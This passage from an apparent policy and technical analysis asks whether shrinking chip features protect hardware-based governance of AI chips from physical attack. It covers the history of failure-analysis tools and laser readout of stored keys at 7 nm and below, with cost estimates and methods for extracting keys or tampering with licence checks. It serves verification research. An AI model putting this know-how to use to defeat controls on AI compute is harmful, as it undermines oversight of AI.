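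Ansari applies similar reasoning to governed AI chips and sorts attackers by their resources. A company that wants to avoid licence fees would mostly look for flaws in the firmware or the licence check. A well-funded non-state group might also measure the chip's power use to extract a key, or disturb its voltage to corrupt the check. States with failure-analysis laboratories could edit circuits, probe wires and reverse-engineer whole chips.

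Ansari therefore accepts that a state can defeat a single chip, but argues that "these attacks do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. He doesn't estimate the cost. He is more worried that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture that would be in every chip of a production run. The boundary between his groups also looks less firm for reading a chip than for editing one, because anyone with $300 an hour may be able to rent an optical probe.

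None of this depends on feature size. But if the cost of an attack protects a chip, small features can help by making each attack slower, harder and more likely to ruin the chip. A designer would then have some reason to prefer a newer process, without relying on it to stop a state attacker.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that states can probably defeat even the best secure enclosures available today, but that the extra cost per device is hard to estimate. It adds that tampering with governance circuits on the AI chip itself would probably require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam.

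Ansari thinks the right standard is tamper-evident hardware, because a determined state may succeed in attacking its own chips. Inspectors should be able to find out later if it does, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident hardware from tamper-proof hardware, which no relevant attacker can defeat, and tamper-resistant hardware, which some attackers can afford to defeat and others can't.

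Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar standard in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They say that secure boot, the feature that lets a chip run only approved system software, must be at least tamper-evident, with random inspections unless it is also tamper-proof. They write that on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges", and one expert they interviewed said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained.

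When Baker and colleagues discuss nanometre-scale features, they worry that these slow down inspectors, who may have to strip sample chips layer by layer and scan them to find hidden circuits. They suggest speeding this up by stripping several copies to different depths and scanning them all at once, which requires more equipment and more chips. A smaller process therefore makes inspection, as well as attack, more expensive.

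Tamper evidence also works only if somebody checks for it and the holder cares about being caught. A country that has signed a treaty may care a great deal, but a smuggler who has already taken the chips out of inspectors' reach can break every seal on them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore recommends tamper-evident enclosures for places where inspectors can visit and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. It suggests borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Some older seals can apparently be broken, but it would probably be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed.

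### What each view predicts

If small features protect chips, published attacks on working chips should become less common below 7 nm and stay rare even as researchers get better equipment. If the tools keep up, researchers should successfully attack chips made on each new process, perhaps a few years after its launch. If small features mainly make attacks more expensive, laboratories should keep defeating single chips, but attacks on whole shipments should remain rare unless breaking one chip gives access to many. The three views differ on five questions. The table extends each argument to questions that its supporters did not always address.

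| Question | If small features protect | If tools keep up | If small features raise the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can probes still read the circuit? | No, neighbouring gates blur together | Yes, ones and zeros still look different | Yes, but each reading takes longer |
| Can ion beams still alter it? | Common beams are too coarse | Better beams become available | Yes, but slowly and with many ruined chips |
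| Does power wiring on the back shut the tools out? | Yes, it blocks the light | Only until new methods spread | No, but it adds work and risk |
| How much does the attacker's ignorance of the design matter? | A great deal | Little, since reverse engineering can fill the gap | It adds a large cost, mostly paid once |
| Can the attack extend to thousands of chips? | No | Yes, once it is automated | Only if the cost per chip falls far enough |

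The answers affect each other. For instance, reading a circuit may require altering it first. To take their snapshots, Krachenfels and colleagues had to keep the chip's data from changing. An attacker can do this easily if the clock signal comes from outside the chip. If the chip generates its own clock, the researchers suggest cutting the clock wire with an ion beam and supplying a replacement signal through fine needles. A chip whose circuits are too small for ion beams to alter might therefore also be safer from optical probes.

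Power wiring on the back of the chip would affect both sides of the argument about reading. Boit and Scholz thought attackers had such an advantage because no metal stood between them and the transistors. Tan and colleagues also assumed that light could get in, unless the designer chose unusual silicon, and argued about how much detail it could resolve.

The cost of an attack can depend on what the attacker knows, even with the same tool. At the rental rate they quote, Krachenfels and colleagues estimated that reading a key split into three parts would cost $325 if the attacker knew where the chip stored it. Without that knowledge, reading even a key split into two parts would cost $7,200, because the attacker would have to image every register several times. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so the first attack would cost about 1% of the chip's price and the second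 nearly a quarter. These estimates are for a tiny test circuit, and the cost rises with the number of registers on the chip.

How many chips an attacker needs depends on the rule the chips enforce. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that even a few compromised chips would allow some violations, though large-scale violations would take many more. An attack that costs more than a new chip would be useless to someone who wants cheap computing power, but it might be worth paying for once if the chip held a secret that also worked on all the others.

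## How analysis tools followed earlier process generations

Analysis tools mostly followed earlier processes, and people who expect them to follow the next one can cite that record. From the 1980s to about 2022, engineers found some way to analyse each new generation of processor. But the new tools were sometimes coarser than the old ones or destroyed the chip, and electron-beam probing took about twenty years to return after a change in packaging blocked it. Makers of stacked flash memory also sold their chips for years without any known way to reach a single cell while the chip was running.

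### From needles to electron beams

Engineers originally measured a voltage inside a chip by touching the wire with a fine tungsten needle. According to *Voltage Measurement by Electron-Beam Probing*, needles became unsuitable once wires were 2 micrometres wide or less, which happened in the early 1980s. The needle was so large compared with the wire that it damaged the chip's surface, and its electrical load could delay the signal or make the circuit malfunction. Operators also had to place the needle using an optical microscope. This went from "painfully tedious to nearly impossible" as wires shrank below what the microscope could resolve, according to Electronic Design's *Bringing Mechanical Probing Out of the Stone Age*.

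An electron beam can read a wire's voltage without touching the wire, because the voltage affects how many electrons reach the detector. Toolmakers foresaw the problem with needles and developed the new method in advance, so analysts spent little or no time without a working method. Toolmakers also made the new method easier to use. Semitracks' *Dynamic voltage contrast* describes one electron-beam instrument, Schlumberger's IDS-5000, which linked the microscope to the chip's design data so that designers and failure analysts could share information.

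Focused ion beams arrived at about the same time. Seiko Instruments and Micrion began selling them for chip work in the mid-1980s, and Intel first used one for a major circuit edit in 1989. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*, by Livengood, Tan and colleagues, describes how Intel demonstrated its new 486 processor at a trade show that April. The processors on stage worked only because engineers had rewired each one, cutting a wire in the second metal layer and depositing a new tungsten wire 400 micrometres long.

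### Flip chips and the move to the back

Electron-beam probers and ion beams both worked from the front of the chip, where the wiring was. In the mid-1990s, processor makers began to adopt flip-chip mounting, which allowed faster connections and better cooling but turned the wiring towards the package. Chips were also gaining more layers of metal, so the lower wires were getting hard to reach even in chips that still faced up.

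In 1996 David Vallett of IBM, in *An overview of CMOS VLSI failure analysis*, predicted that flip-chip packaging would make existing front-side methods, including electron-beam testing and the detection of light from faulty transistors, obsolete. He suggested relying more on diagnosis software and adapting the instruments to work from the back of the chip. In 1998 *Failure Analysis of Advanced Microprocessors through Backside Approaches*, by Wilhite, Pabbisetty and colleagues, reported that conventional techniques no longer applied to the new packages and described how the team had modified those techniques.

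In January 1998, SEMATECH, the research consortium of the large US chipmakers, was still worried about failure analysis. *Overview of Quality and Reliability Issues in the National Technology Roadmap* (Barpoulis, 1998) said that flip chips reduced what an analyst could physically observe "to almost nil", and the consortium's failure analysts called for breakthroughs in observing circuits from the back. They admitted that their methods "often lag" manufacturing, because analysts usually develop a method only after encountering the type of failure it is for. They also underestimated how fast they would have to work. Their roadmap expected 100 nm features in 2007, the year Intel began selling processors made on its 45 nm process.

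By then two companies already had replacements. IBM invented picosecond imaging in 1996 and used it on its processors from then on, according to *Picosecond imaging circuit analysis of ULSI microprocessors* (2002). The method times the faint flashes of infrared light that transistors give off as they switch. In 1998, Intel engineers reported using an infrared laser to read signals through the silicon in processors running at more than 400 MHz. Schlumberger later sold laser probers for flip chips. Other companies waited longer for some of these tools. In 2001, engineers were still explaining at conferences how ordinary debug teams might adopt picosecond imaging.

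The new infrared methods worked on running chips and restored engineers' ability to read circuits, but they showed less detail than an electron beam. Infrared light blurs anything much smaller than its wavelength of about a micrometre.

Circuit edit recovered more completely. Nicholas Antoniou of Micrion wrote in the late 1990s that editing flip chips had "almost vanished" as a way of making prototypes. His paper *FIB technology keeps pace with process and packaging developments* compared the task to brain surgery through the patient's feet, because the engineer first had to remove hundreds of micrometres of silicon. Livengood and colleagues date the first ion-beam tool for flip chips to 1996. Micrion's version had an infrared camera that could image the circuit through the silicon, a much faster way of removing silicon, and a stage that could position the chip to within a quarter of a micrometre.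 The tool could dig a trench 230 micrometres deep in about 20 minutes.

Antoniou was promoting his employer's product when he predicted that flip chips would eventually be easier to edit than older chips, but the prediction had some merit. *Physical IC debug* (Boit, Schlangen and colleagues, 2008) describes connecting to any transistor from the back of the chip, including in places that no metal wire reached, with hardly any change in the circuits' performance. The edits also became finer. Livengood and colleagues report that the holes Intel's engineers made to reach a wire shrank from 1.2 micrometres for the 130 nm generation in 2002 to 120 nm for the 32 nm generation in 2010. The holes became ten times smaller, while the number in the node's name fell by a factor of four.

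### Better lenses and the return of the needle

In 2001, an ordinary microscope looking through the back of a chip could resolve details of about 500 nm, but chipmakers were already making features of 130 nm. *Silicon hemisphere nails resolution* (Laser Focus World, 2001) reported that researchers at Boston University had improved the resolution by placing a silicon lens directly on the back of the chip. Light then passed from the circuit into the lens without first crossing into air, so the microscope could collect light at much steeper angles. *High spatial resolution subsurface microscopy* (Goldberg, Unlu and Ippolito, 2001) reported resolving details of 230 nm with this lens.

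This more than doubled the resolution, but the smallest details it could resolve were still almost twice as large as the smallest chip features at the time. Later versions did only slightly better. *The IC Ultra-Thin Back Surface* (2022) puts the limit at about 180 nm, which is well suited to the 40 nm generation but to nothing newer. As circuits kept shrinking, infrared light could often show only roughly where a fault was.

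To find the faulty transistor within that area, engineers returned to needles. They polished away the wiring and touched the exposed contacts with far finer probes, guided by an atomic force or electron microscope instead of an optical one. Boit and colleagues cite such work from 2006, and *Role of microscopy in advanced semiconductor failure analysis*, from 2010, lists probing inside an electron microscope among the techniques in use. Boit and colleagues considered the process slow and full of risks. If the fault was in the wiring, the analyst might polish it away before finding it.

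FinFET chips, whose transistors have fin-shaped channels, made nanoprobing hard to avoid. Thermo Fisher Scientific says that analysts used to find the defect in more than 90% of cases without nanoprobing, but now do so in less than 5% at the newest nodes. With nanoprobing, it says, the rate is above 90% again. Thermo Fisher sells nanoprobers and doesn't explain how it arrived at these numbers, but it plausibly attributes the drop to smaller transistors being easier to miss when analysts cut the slice for the final image.

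Electron-beam probing also came back, though much later. The electrons cannot pass through thick silicon, but Boit and colleagues thinned part of a chip from the back until only a few hundred nanometres remained, and the circuit kept working. They then read signals from a 90 nm chip with a ten-year-old electron-beam prober and predicted that the method would suit several more generations. *Electron beam probing of active advanced FinFET circuit with fin level resolution* (2018) describes the method's first use on complete, working 14 nm and 10 nm FinFET chips, with a resolution finer than a single fin. By 2020, Intel was using a prober it had built itself, as described in *High Spatial and Energy Resolution Fault Isolation by Electron Beam Probing* (Joshi, Tong and colleagues).

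The table shows the main transitions by process generation. The gaps are approximate because they mostly depend on publication dates. A company that built its own tool may have had it earlier, while others had to wait until they could buy one.

| Process generation | What stopped working | What replaced it | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 µm (early 1980s) | Needles on wires | Electron-beam probers, from Schlumberger and others | Little or none |
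| 350 to 250 nm (1995 to 1998) | Electron-beam probing from the front | Picosecond imaging (IBM, 1996) and laser probing (Intel, 1998), both coarser | One to three years; about 20 years until electron beams returned |
| 350 to 250 nm (1995 to 1998) | Circuit edit from the front | Ion beams working from the back (1996), from Micrion and others | One to three years |
| 130 nm (2001) | Ordinary infrared lenses | Silicon lens on the back of the chip (Boston University, 2001) | Little, but still coarser than the features |
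| About 65 nm (2006), then FinFETs | Finding one faulty transistor with light | Nanoprobing, after which the chip no longer runs | Probably short |
| Stacked flash (from 2013) | Reaching a single cell in a running chip | Nothing known in 2023 | At least ten years |

### What the field's own engineers predicted

Failure analysts have often warned that their methods would soon stop working. Sandia National Laboratories' *Future technology challenges for failure analysis* (1995) said the field would need new paradigms to keep pace. Vallett's 1996 prediction was largely right about flip chips, and the industry adopted both of his remedies.

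Many later warnings were too pessimistic. In *Semiconductor Product Analysis Challenges Based on the 1999 ITRS* (2000), Joseph, Anderson and colleagues from IBM, Sandia, AMD and Motorola expected that methods which look for light or heat from a faulty transistor would become too insensitive to tell it from a good one. Eight years later, Boit and colleagues still called light emission the standard technique for analysing how a circuit behaves. The signal weakens as supply voltages fall, but they cited recent studies suggesting that this might not be a severe problem.

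In 2003, Weizman and Baruch warned in *VLSI Design for Functional Failure Analysis* that laser probing and timed emission would become difficult below 90 nm. More than half of the transistors in a 90 nm process were less than 0.4 micrometres wide, and a measurement of one that small would take unreasonably long. Signals from neighbouring transistors would also mix. They wanted designers to make important parts of the circuit easier to probe.

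Twelve years later, engineers were still using infrared probing but worried about its resolution. Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2015 Contactless Fault Isolation User Group* reports a talk in which Christian Boit said that infrared light with a silicon lens was good only for processes above 20 nm. He thought future processes would need at least twice the resolution. But *The IC Ultra-Thin Back Surface* says that infrared methods still worked down to 14 nm, and other engineers have since used silicon lenses to diagnose faults in 7 nm chips.

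Boit and the others were roughly right about resolution, but they underestimated how much experienced analysts could do with a blurred signal if they could simulate the circuit to work out which transistor was responsible.

Visible-light probing, the expected successor to infrared probing, also had a difficult start. Visible light has a shorter wavelength and so gives a sharper image, but silicon absorbs it, so engineers must first thin the chip to a few micrometres. *Thermal Exposure Effects of Backside Thinned Flip-Chip Device on Visible Light Probing* (2018) says that this preparation "greatly hindered" adoption. In their tutorial *Flip-Chip and Backside Techniques*, Cole, Fishgrab and colleagues (2019) put the price of thinning tools at $25,000 to $1.2 million and noted that few companies supplied them. Each type of sample needed its own approach. Zhang points out in *The EDFAS FA Technology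 Roadmap Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary* that the problem has grown since, because the sharpest optical and electron-beam methods need ever thinner silicon or none at all.

Boit also made a prediction about the transmission electron microscope, which takes the final image of a defect. *Failure analysis concepts for microelectronics technologies and manufacturing of the future* (Boit, Weiland and colleagues, 2001) said that shrinking features would make the microscope mandatory and obsolete at the same time. It became mandatory but not obsolete, and analysts still depend on it 25 years later. They want more than it can easily provide, however. A 2023 roadmap summary in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* calls for images that identify and locate individual atoms in three dimensions throughout a cube 50 nm on a side, and lists this as a gap. The summary projects no reduction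 in the cube's size for later generations, because transistors are growing taller as they get narrower.

Some predictions were too optimistic. In its 1998 roadmap, SEMATECH expected scanning probes, which trace a surface with a tiny tip, to help replace electron beams for measuring signals inside chips. Two years later, Joseph and colleagues noted that many of the wires were buried, and nobody could reach them with a probe while keeping the rest of the chip working. Scanning probes did become common, but mostly on chips from which analysts had already removed the wiring.

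It is hard to judge how accurate such warnings were, because failure analysts issue them partly to attract investment. If the tool then gets funded and built, the warning looks mistaken even though it may have helped make that happen. Joseph and colleagues had good reason to ask for help, since laboratories buy far fewer instruments than factories do and a toolmaker may not recover the cost of developing one. They recommended consortia and partnerships with universities. The silicon lens came from a university, as did much of the early work on electron-beam probing from the back of the chip.

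The industry did not learn to plan ahead after the trouble with flip chips. Antoniou, who had described how circuit edit recovered in the 1990s, helped to introduce the field's new roadmap in 2022. He wrote in *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap* that companies developing a new technology still generally treated the means of finding its defects as "an afterthought".

### Memory cells that nobody can reach

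Flash memory is the clearest exception to the pattern. Manufacturers used to make it smaller by shrinking its cells, but in 2013 Samsung began mass production of flash with cells stacked on top of one another. According to the 2023 roadmap summary, manufacturers had reached 176 layers and could pass 512 by 2027.

The cells are stacked in rings around vertical channels. An analyst cannot reach one from the top without destroying what lies above it, and according to the summary, there is "no known technique" for getting visible access to the cells while the memory keeps working. Analysts can still cut the chip open, but they struggle to polish a cross-section of such a tall stack evenly.

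This did not stop manufacturers from selling stacked flash in enormous quantities. A memory chip can test itself and identify a bad cell by its address, so an engineer knows where the fault is before using any instrument. The chip can also correct errors and replace bad blocks with spare ones. Because all the cells are alike, manufacturers can learn much of what they need from statistics.

Stacking gives a secret only limited protection. If a designer stored a key in stacked flash, an attacker could not probe the cell that held it, but the chip would have to send the key out of the stack over ordinary wires whenever it was used, and the attacker could try to read it there. The licence-checking circuits of a governed AI chip would be in the processor's logic, which has only one layer of transistors. The experimental stacked transistors from Intel and Samsung have two. Hiding a circuit by burying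 it would require much deeper stacks of logic than anyone makes today.

### Predicting the next transition

Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed. If s out of n earlier attempts succeeded and nothing else is known, that chance is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Engineers found some replacement in five of the table's six cases, so the estimate is 6/8, or 75%.

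Someone trying to attack a working chip, however, may need a replacement tool that keeps the chip running, shows at least as much detail as the tool before it, and arrives within about three years. Only three cases meet this standard: the change from needles to electron beams, the move of circuit edit to the back of the chip, and the silicon lens. The estimate then falls to 4/8, or 50%. Neither figure is reliable, because reclassifying a single case moves it by more than 12 percentage points. The rule also assumes that the cases are alike and independent, which they are not.

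Most of the successes since the mid-1990s depended on the back of the chip, which happened to be bare silicon that analysts could see through and thin. They turned to it when flip-chip packaging covered the front. Laser probing, the silicon lens, the newer form of circuit edit and the renewed use of electron beams all worked through the back. Backside power delivery puts metal there too. Analysts had lost access to a whole side of the chip only once before, in the move to flip chips, and that time they could use the other side.

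## Whether probes can still read circuits smaller than the wavelength of light

Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips still have plain silicon behind their transistors, so infrared light can reach the transistors from the back. But even the sharpest infrared spot covers several transistors. How much an analyst can read depends largely on what they already know about the circuit. AMD engineers who had the full design picked out single signals at 7 nm, and Nvidia engineers were still working with laser probes at 3 nm in 2025. It is much less clear what someone without the design could read.

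### How reflected light carries a signal

Silicon is transparent at wavelengths above roughly 1.1 micrometres, and a thinned chip also lets through enough light at 1064 nm, a common laser wavelength. The laser light enters through the back of the chip, passes through the transistors and partly reflects back to a detector. When a transistor switches, the density of mobile charges inside it changes, and these charges absorb some of the light. Ravikumar, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *Super-resolution laser probing of integrated circuits using algorithmic methods*, give a formula for this effect. For one type of charge it simplifies to

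Δα ∝ λ² × ΔN

where Δα is the change in absorption, λ is the wavelength and ΔN is the change in the density of charges. If the density changes by 10¹⁷ charges per cubic centimetre, the absorption changes by 0.1 per centimetre. Light crossing 100 nm of such silicon loses about one extra part in a million.

The reflected power therefore varies by only a few microwatts, so engineers have to repeat a test millions of times and average the results. This doesn't take long, since a million runs of a 3-microsecond test take three seconds.

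If the laser stays on one spot, the average shows how the signal there rises and falls during the test. This is laser voltage probing, which Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2024) calls the de facto standard for electrical fault analysis. Searching a chip this way, one transistor at a time, would take far too long, so to find the right spot, engineers make part of the circuit switch at a known frequency, such as 1 MHz, and scan the laser across the area. A filter keeps only variations at that frequency, so the transistors switching at it show up as bright areas on a dark map.

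Neither method can show a bit that never changes, such as a key held in a register, so Krachenfels and colleagues varied the supply voltage for their snapshots. They did this at a known frequency, which let the same kind of filter pick out the transistors that were on. A simple storage cell keeps its bit in two inverters that feed each other and contain four transistors in total. Two diagonally opposite transistors are on when the cell holds a 1, and the other two are on when it holds a 0, so the operator can read the bit from which diagonal lights up.

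Splitting the key into random parts did not protect it, because the attack needs only one scan. However, the chip's data must not change during the scan, and holding it constant seemed to require an ion beam if the chip generates its own clock.

In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) rapidly lowered the supply voltage of a 28 nm programmable chip until its transistors stopped switching but its registers still held their data, and then read bits with a laser. The clock and voltage sensors they tested did not prevent this. A chip whose circuits are too small for ion beams to alter may therefore have less protection against optical probes than the earlier work suggested.

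### What the resolution formula gives

Cole and colleagues give the usual formula for the smallest distance at which a microscope can separate two points:

d = 0.61 λ / NA

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. It equals n sin θ, where n is the refractive index of the material in front of the lens and θ is half the angle of the cone. In air n is 1, so NA cannot exceed 1, and a very good lens reaches about 0.9. With a silicon contact lens on the back of the chip, n is about 3.5, which allows an NA of about 3.1.

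The table applies the formula to several kinds of light. The last column shows how many gates fit into the distance d at the 45 nm gate pitch of TSMC's N3 process.

| Light | NA | d | Gates within d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1064 nm laser, lens in air | 0.9 | 721 nm | 16 |
| 1064 nm laser, contact lens | 3.1 | 209 nm | 5 |
| 785 nm laser, contact lens | 3.1 | 154 nm | 3 |
| 1200 nm glow from transistors, contact lens | 3.1 | 236 nm | 5 |
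| 2500 nm glow from transistors, contact lens | 3.1 | 492 nm | 11 |

Published resolution figures vary somewhat with the lens and with how researchers define resolution. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026) gives 170 nm for a 1064 nm laser with a gallium arsenide lens, and 210 nm for a 1300 nm laser with a silicon lens. Ravikumar and colleagues used a spot 183 nm wide, measured at half its maximum brightness.

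None of these values is close to 45 nm. At an NA of 3.1, separating two neighbouring gates would require a wavelength of about 230 nm. Silicon absorbs ultraviolet light of that wavelength within about ten nanometres, so no improvement in lenses will let an ordinary microscope resolve single gates through the back of a chip.

However, an attacker who wants a key needs to see single bits, which take up more room than single gates. In a processor's registers, each bit sits in a flip-flop, a cell of about two dozen transistors. At a 5 nm-class gate pitch of 51 nm, a flip-flop is very roughly 1 micrometre long and 0.2 micrometres high. About five laser spots would fit along its length, although each would also slightly overlap the cells above and below.

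Dense memory is harder to read. A bit in TSMC's 2 nm test memory is about 160 nm across, which is smaller than the optical probe's spot. A designer worried about optical probing might therefore prefer to keep a key in dense memory, but the chip would still have to move the key into registers to use it.

### Locating a source that is already known

The formula gives the distance at which two unknown points blur into one. An analyst who knows which transistors are under the spot can do much better, because they can locate the centre of a blurred spot to within far less than the spot's width. They can also predict how those transistors will look when blurred together and check the prediction against the measurement.

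This difference explains much of the disagreement about optical probing. Tan and colleagues, who expected the signals from 7 nm gates to merge, were considering an observer who must distinguish individual gates, while Krachenfels and colleagues were considering an attacker who only has to tell two known patterns apart.

Ravikumar and colleagues, from AMD and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, tested how much such knowledge can help. They probed a 7 nm chip with more than 40 transistors in an area of 670 by 480 nm, where their laser spot covered about three transistors. They could not see the boundaries between blocks of transistors in the infrared image, so they could not tell from it where the laser was pointing.

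They solved this with a simulation. They divided the layout of a cell into squares 1 nm wide and estimated how strongly each square would affect the light. A model of the circuit supplied the voltage in each square at every moment of the test. They then predicted the reflected signal P for each possible position of the laser:

P(x₀, y₀, t) ∝ Σ M(x, y) × T(x, y, t) × L(x − x₀, y − y₀)

M is the strength of each square's effect, T is the square's electrical state, and L is the brightness of the laser spot, which fades with distance from the spot's centre. The sum covers every square in the cell.

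The team measured the signal at 23 positions about 32 nm apart and compared each result with predictions at steps of 1 nm. The best match showed where the laser was, to within 10 nm at some positions but only to within 16 or 34 nm at others, probably because the neighbouring transistors were all behaving similarly.

To extract one signal from the mixture, they simulated the cell without the wire they were interested in and subtracted the result from the measurement:

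R(t) = W(t) − C × S(t)

W is the measured signal, S is the simulated background and C is a scaling factor. A digital signal should have only two levels, so C was chosen to make R fall most cleanly into two groups.

The signal extracted from parts of four fins had a 97% correlation with the signal the circuit should have produced, and the signal from parts of two fins had a 90% correlation. For a pair of gates only about 10 nm wide, one eighteenth of the spot's diameter, the correlation was still 58.9%.

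If the noise is random and an observer judges each bit from a single sample, these correlations correspond to error rates of roughly 0.003% for the four fins, 2% for the two fins and 23% for the gates. Averaging about ten times as many measurements would reduce the 23% to 1%. Noise alone therefore does not prevent an observer who can repeat the measurement from reading even the smallest gates.

The method also found a real fault. Electrical tests on a rejected 7 nm processor pointed to one cell with three inputs. The cell's signal correlated only 84% with the signal predicted for a healthy one. The team simulated more than twenty possible short circuits, and one matched the measurement at 96%. They then removed the wiring and touched the suspected transistor with needles, which confirmed a short between the predicted points. AMD's engineers have patented the method and have an interest in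 its success, but the needle test was an independent check.

Ravikumar and colleagues expect their method's resolution to improve as circuits shrink, because a more varied mixture of signals makes each position easier to recognise. That may be true for positioning the laser, but extracting signals will probably become harder, because their smallest target gave the noisiest signal.

They also needed the chip's layout, electrical models of its transistors and the test patterns. Subtracting the background S requires predicting it, and an attacker reading a key may find that neighbouring circuits hold unknown bits too. Three unknown bits in one spot have eight possible combinations, some of which may look almost the same. Moving the laser by 32 nm changes the mixture and gives the attacker more information, but interpreting it still takes an accurate model of the circuit. The AMD result therefore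 weakens Tan and colleagues' claim about merged signals but supports their view that an attacker's ignorance of the design matters.

Mitard and colleagues read bits on a 28 nm chip with much cruder optics. Their sharpest lens had an NA of 0.76 and their light a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres, so the formula gives a resolution of about 1 micrometre. But a programmable chip like theirs surrounds its registers with switches and configuration memory, so the registers lie much further apart than those of an AI processor. Their result and the earlier one at 60 nm are weak evidence of how well the method would work on tightly packed logic.

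### What the industry's roadmap warned about

Signals from neighbouring transistors began to mix at around 28 nm and became a serious problem with fin transistors below 16 nm, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2024). The industry's 2023 roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis predicted that this crosstalk would get worse with nanosheets, the stacked channels of gate-all-around transistors. It also noted that modern design rules make layouts more uniform. Engineers position the laser by matching the infrared image to the layout, and they have few landmarks in a uniform pattern.

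Visible light would reduce the blur. Ravikumar and colleagues cite a visible-light system with a resolution of 110 nm. But according to the roadmap, wavelengths of 500 to 700 nm require thinning the silicon to less than 5 micrometres, about 1% of its original thickness, which is "highly challenging and risky". Silicon that thin also spreads heat poorly, which is a particular problem for an AI processor that can use hundreds of watts.

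Shorter wavelengths have other drawbacks. Because absorption by the charges is proportional to λ², going from 1064 to 785 nm cuts this part of the signal by nearly half but improves resolution by only about a quarter. The light also creates extra charges in the silicon, which makes the signal less clean.

Toolmakers have settled on a compromise. Thermo Fisher Scientific sells a 785 nm laser probe for chips at 10 nm and below, which works with silicon about 5 micrometres thick and has optional extra cooling. At a 75-person meeting on optical methods in November 2025, engineers compared 785 nm with 1064 nm and said the choice often depended on the chip's layers, how thin the silicon had to be and how much heat the chip produced, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026). They discussed pulsing the laser and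 thinning only a small area as possible remedies.

Gate-all-around transistors create a different problem, because the metal gate surrounds the channel and completely hides it from the laser. The roadmap suggested that laser methods might still work, since light could probably reach the source and drain, the two ends of the transistor that current flows between. The AMD results are encouraging. At 7 nm, the gates gave by far the weakest of the three signals, and the two strong ones seem to have come from sources and drains. Laser voltage probing might therefore lose relatively little signal when the channels are hidden.

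The move to gate-all-around transistors might matter more for reading stored bits. Krachenfels and colleagues attribute the bright spots in their snapshots to the changing electric field in the channels of transistors that are on. If most of that signal comes from the channel, gate-all-around transistors could weaken the method most useful to an attacker. If the source and drain contribute enough, the method may still work.

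This question matters most for TSMC's 2 nm process, because it has gate-all-around transistors but keeps its power wiring on the front, so light can still enter through the back.

The roadmap's outlook was most pessimistic for photon emission, the faint infrared glow from transistors that carry current. Newer transistors leak less current and run at lower voltages, so they emit less light, and the light shifts towards longer wavelengths. The roadmap put the wavelengths at 1200 nm and above and the best resolution at about 240 nm, which agrees with the table.

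Engineers at the 2025 meeting also discussed cameras with mercury cadmium telluride detectors, which are sensitive to wavelengths up to about 2500 nm. These cost more than ordinary detectors and need more complicated optics. They can recover some of the lost light, but the resolution at 2500 nm would be almost half a micrometre. An analyst can therefore still use emission to find a suspicious area, but not a particular transistor. Emission is also a poor way to read a single switching event, which very rarely produces a photon.

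### Laser probing below 5 nm

In November 2025, engineers from Nvidia and the software company Synopsys presented methods for aligning infrared images with the layouts of 3 nm chips. *CAD Alignment Methodologies for Accurate and Reliable Optical Fault Isolation* (Schlangen, Bhattacherjee et al., 2025) reports that shrinking circuits affect all optical methods, but laser voltage probing most. The engineers had already lost productivity at 5 nm, and they lost much more at 3 nm.

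This is some of the best evidence on AI chips, because it comes partly from Nvidia, which designs most of them. Its engineers evidently still considered laser probing worth the effort at 3 nm, the process class of Nvidia's Rubin chips. But their result concerns placing the laser correctly when the chip's layout is available, and is not evidence that anyone can read a chosen bit from a 3 nm register.

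Nvidia's engineers have also dealt with another problem the roadmap warned about. According to the roadmap, as published in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* in 2023, a new type of test circuit called the streaming scan network prevented engineers from repeating a test in a loop, which optical methods require. The proceedings of the *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (ASM International, 2025) include an Nvidia paper on a new way to loop tests in chips with this circuit, so the problem apparently lasted only a few years.

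AMD has developed a way to reduce crosstalk by using a second laser. One beam slightly disturbs the target transistor, while the other observes a point further along the same signal path. Signals unrelated to the target stay the same, so the engineer can look only at what changes. *Extracting signals in crosstalk environments through Laser Perturbation Probing* (2026) presents this as an effective solution to the limits of optical resolution. The disturbing beam is wider than a transistor and presumably affects several at once, but only those connected to the observed path should change the result.

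*A new paradigm to soft defect localization and speed path analysis* (Lua, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique to measure faults that appear only at certain voltages or speeds. An attacker might value the technique mainly because it could help trace which transistors belong to a signal path.

Intel engineers tried optical and needle probes on test chips for the 10 nm generation and reported promising results, but said that both techniques needed improvement for 7 nm and beyond (Rahman, Ganguly et al., 2015, *Optical Fault Isolation and Nanoprobing Techniques for the 10 nm Technology Node*). AMD later extended infrared probing to 7 nm by improving the analysis, without changing the hardware. Physical resolution has improved little since then, and engineers have compensated with calculation, which takes more time and requires more knowledge of the circuit.

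### Needles at 2 nm

Nanoprobing avoids the resolution limit of light altogether, because analysts touch the transistors' contacts with needles.

In October 2026, *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026) described three investigations of 2 nm gate-all-around circuits: the circuitry around a memory array, a ring of 100 inverters and a frequency divider. Michael Iwatake of IBM Research co-wrote the paper, according to ISTFA (2026).

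The analysts used photon emission as well as needles, so light was still useful at 2 nm, even though they thought optical methods couldn't reach the resolution they needed. They probed selected points in the lowest metal layer and applied voltages so that connected and disconnected wires differed in brightness under the electron microscope. They also probed the source and drain contacts of single transistors. Finally, they examined thin slices under a transmission electron microscope and found the causes of the failures.

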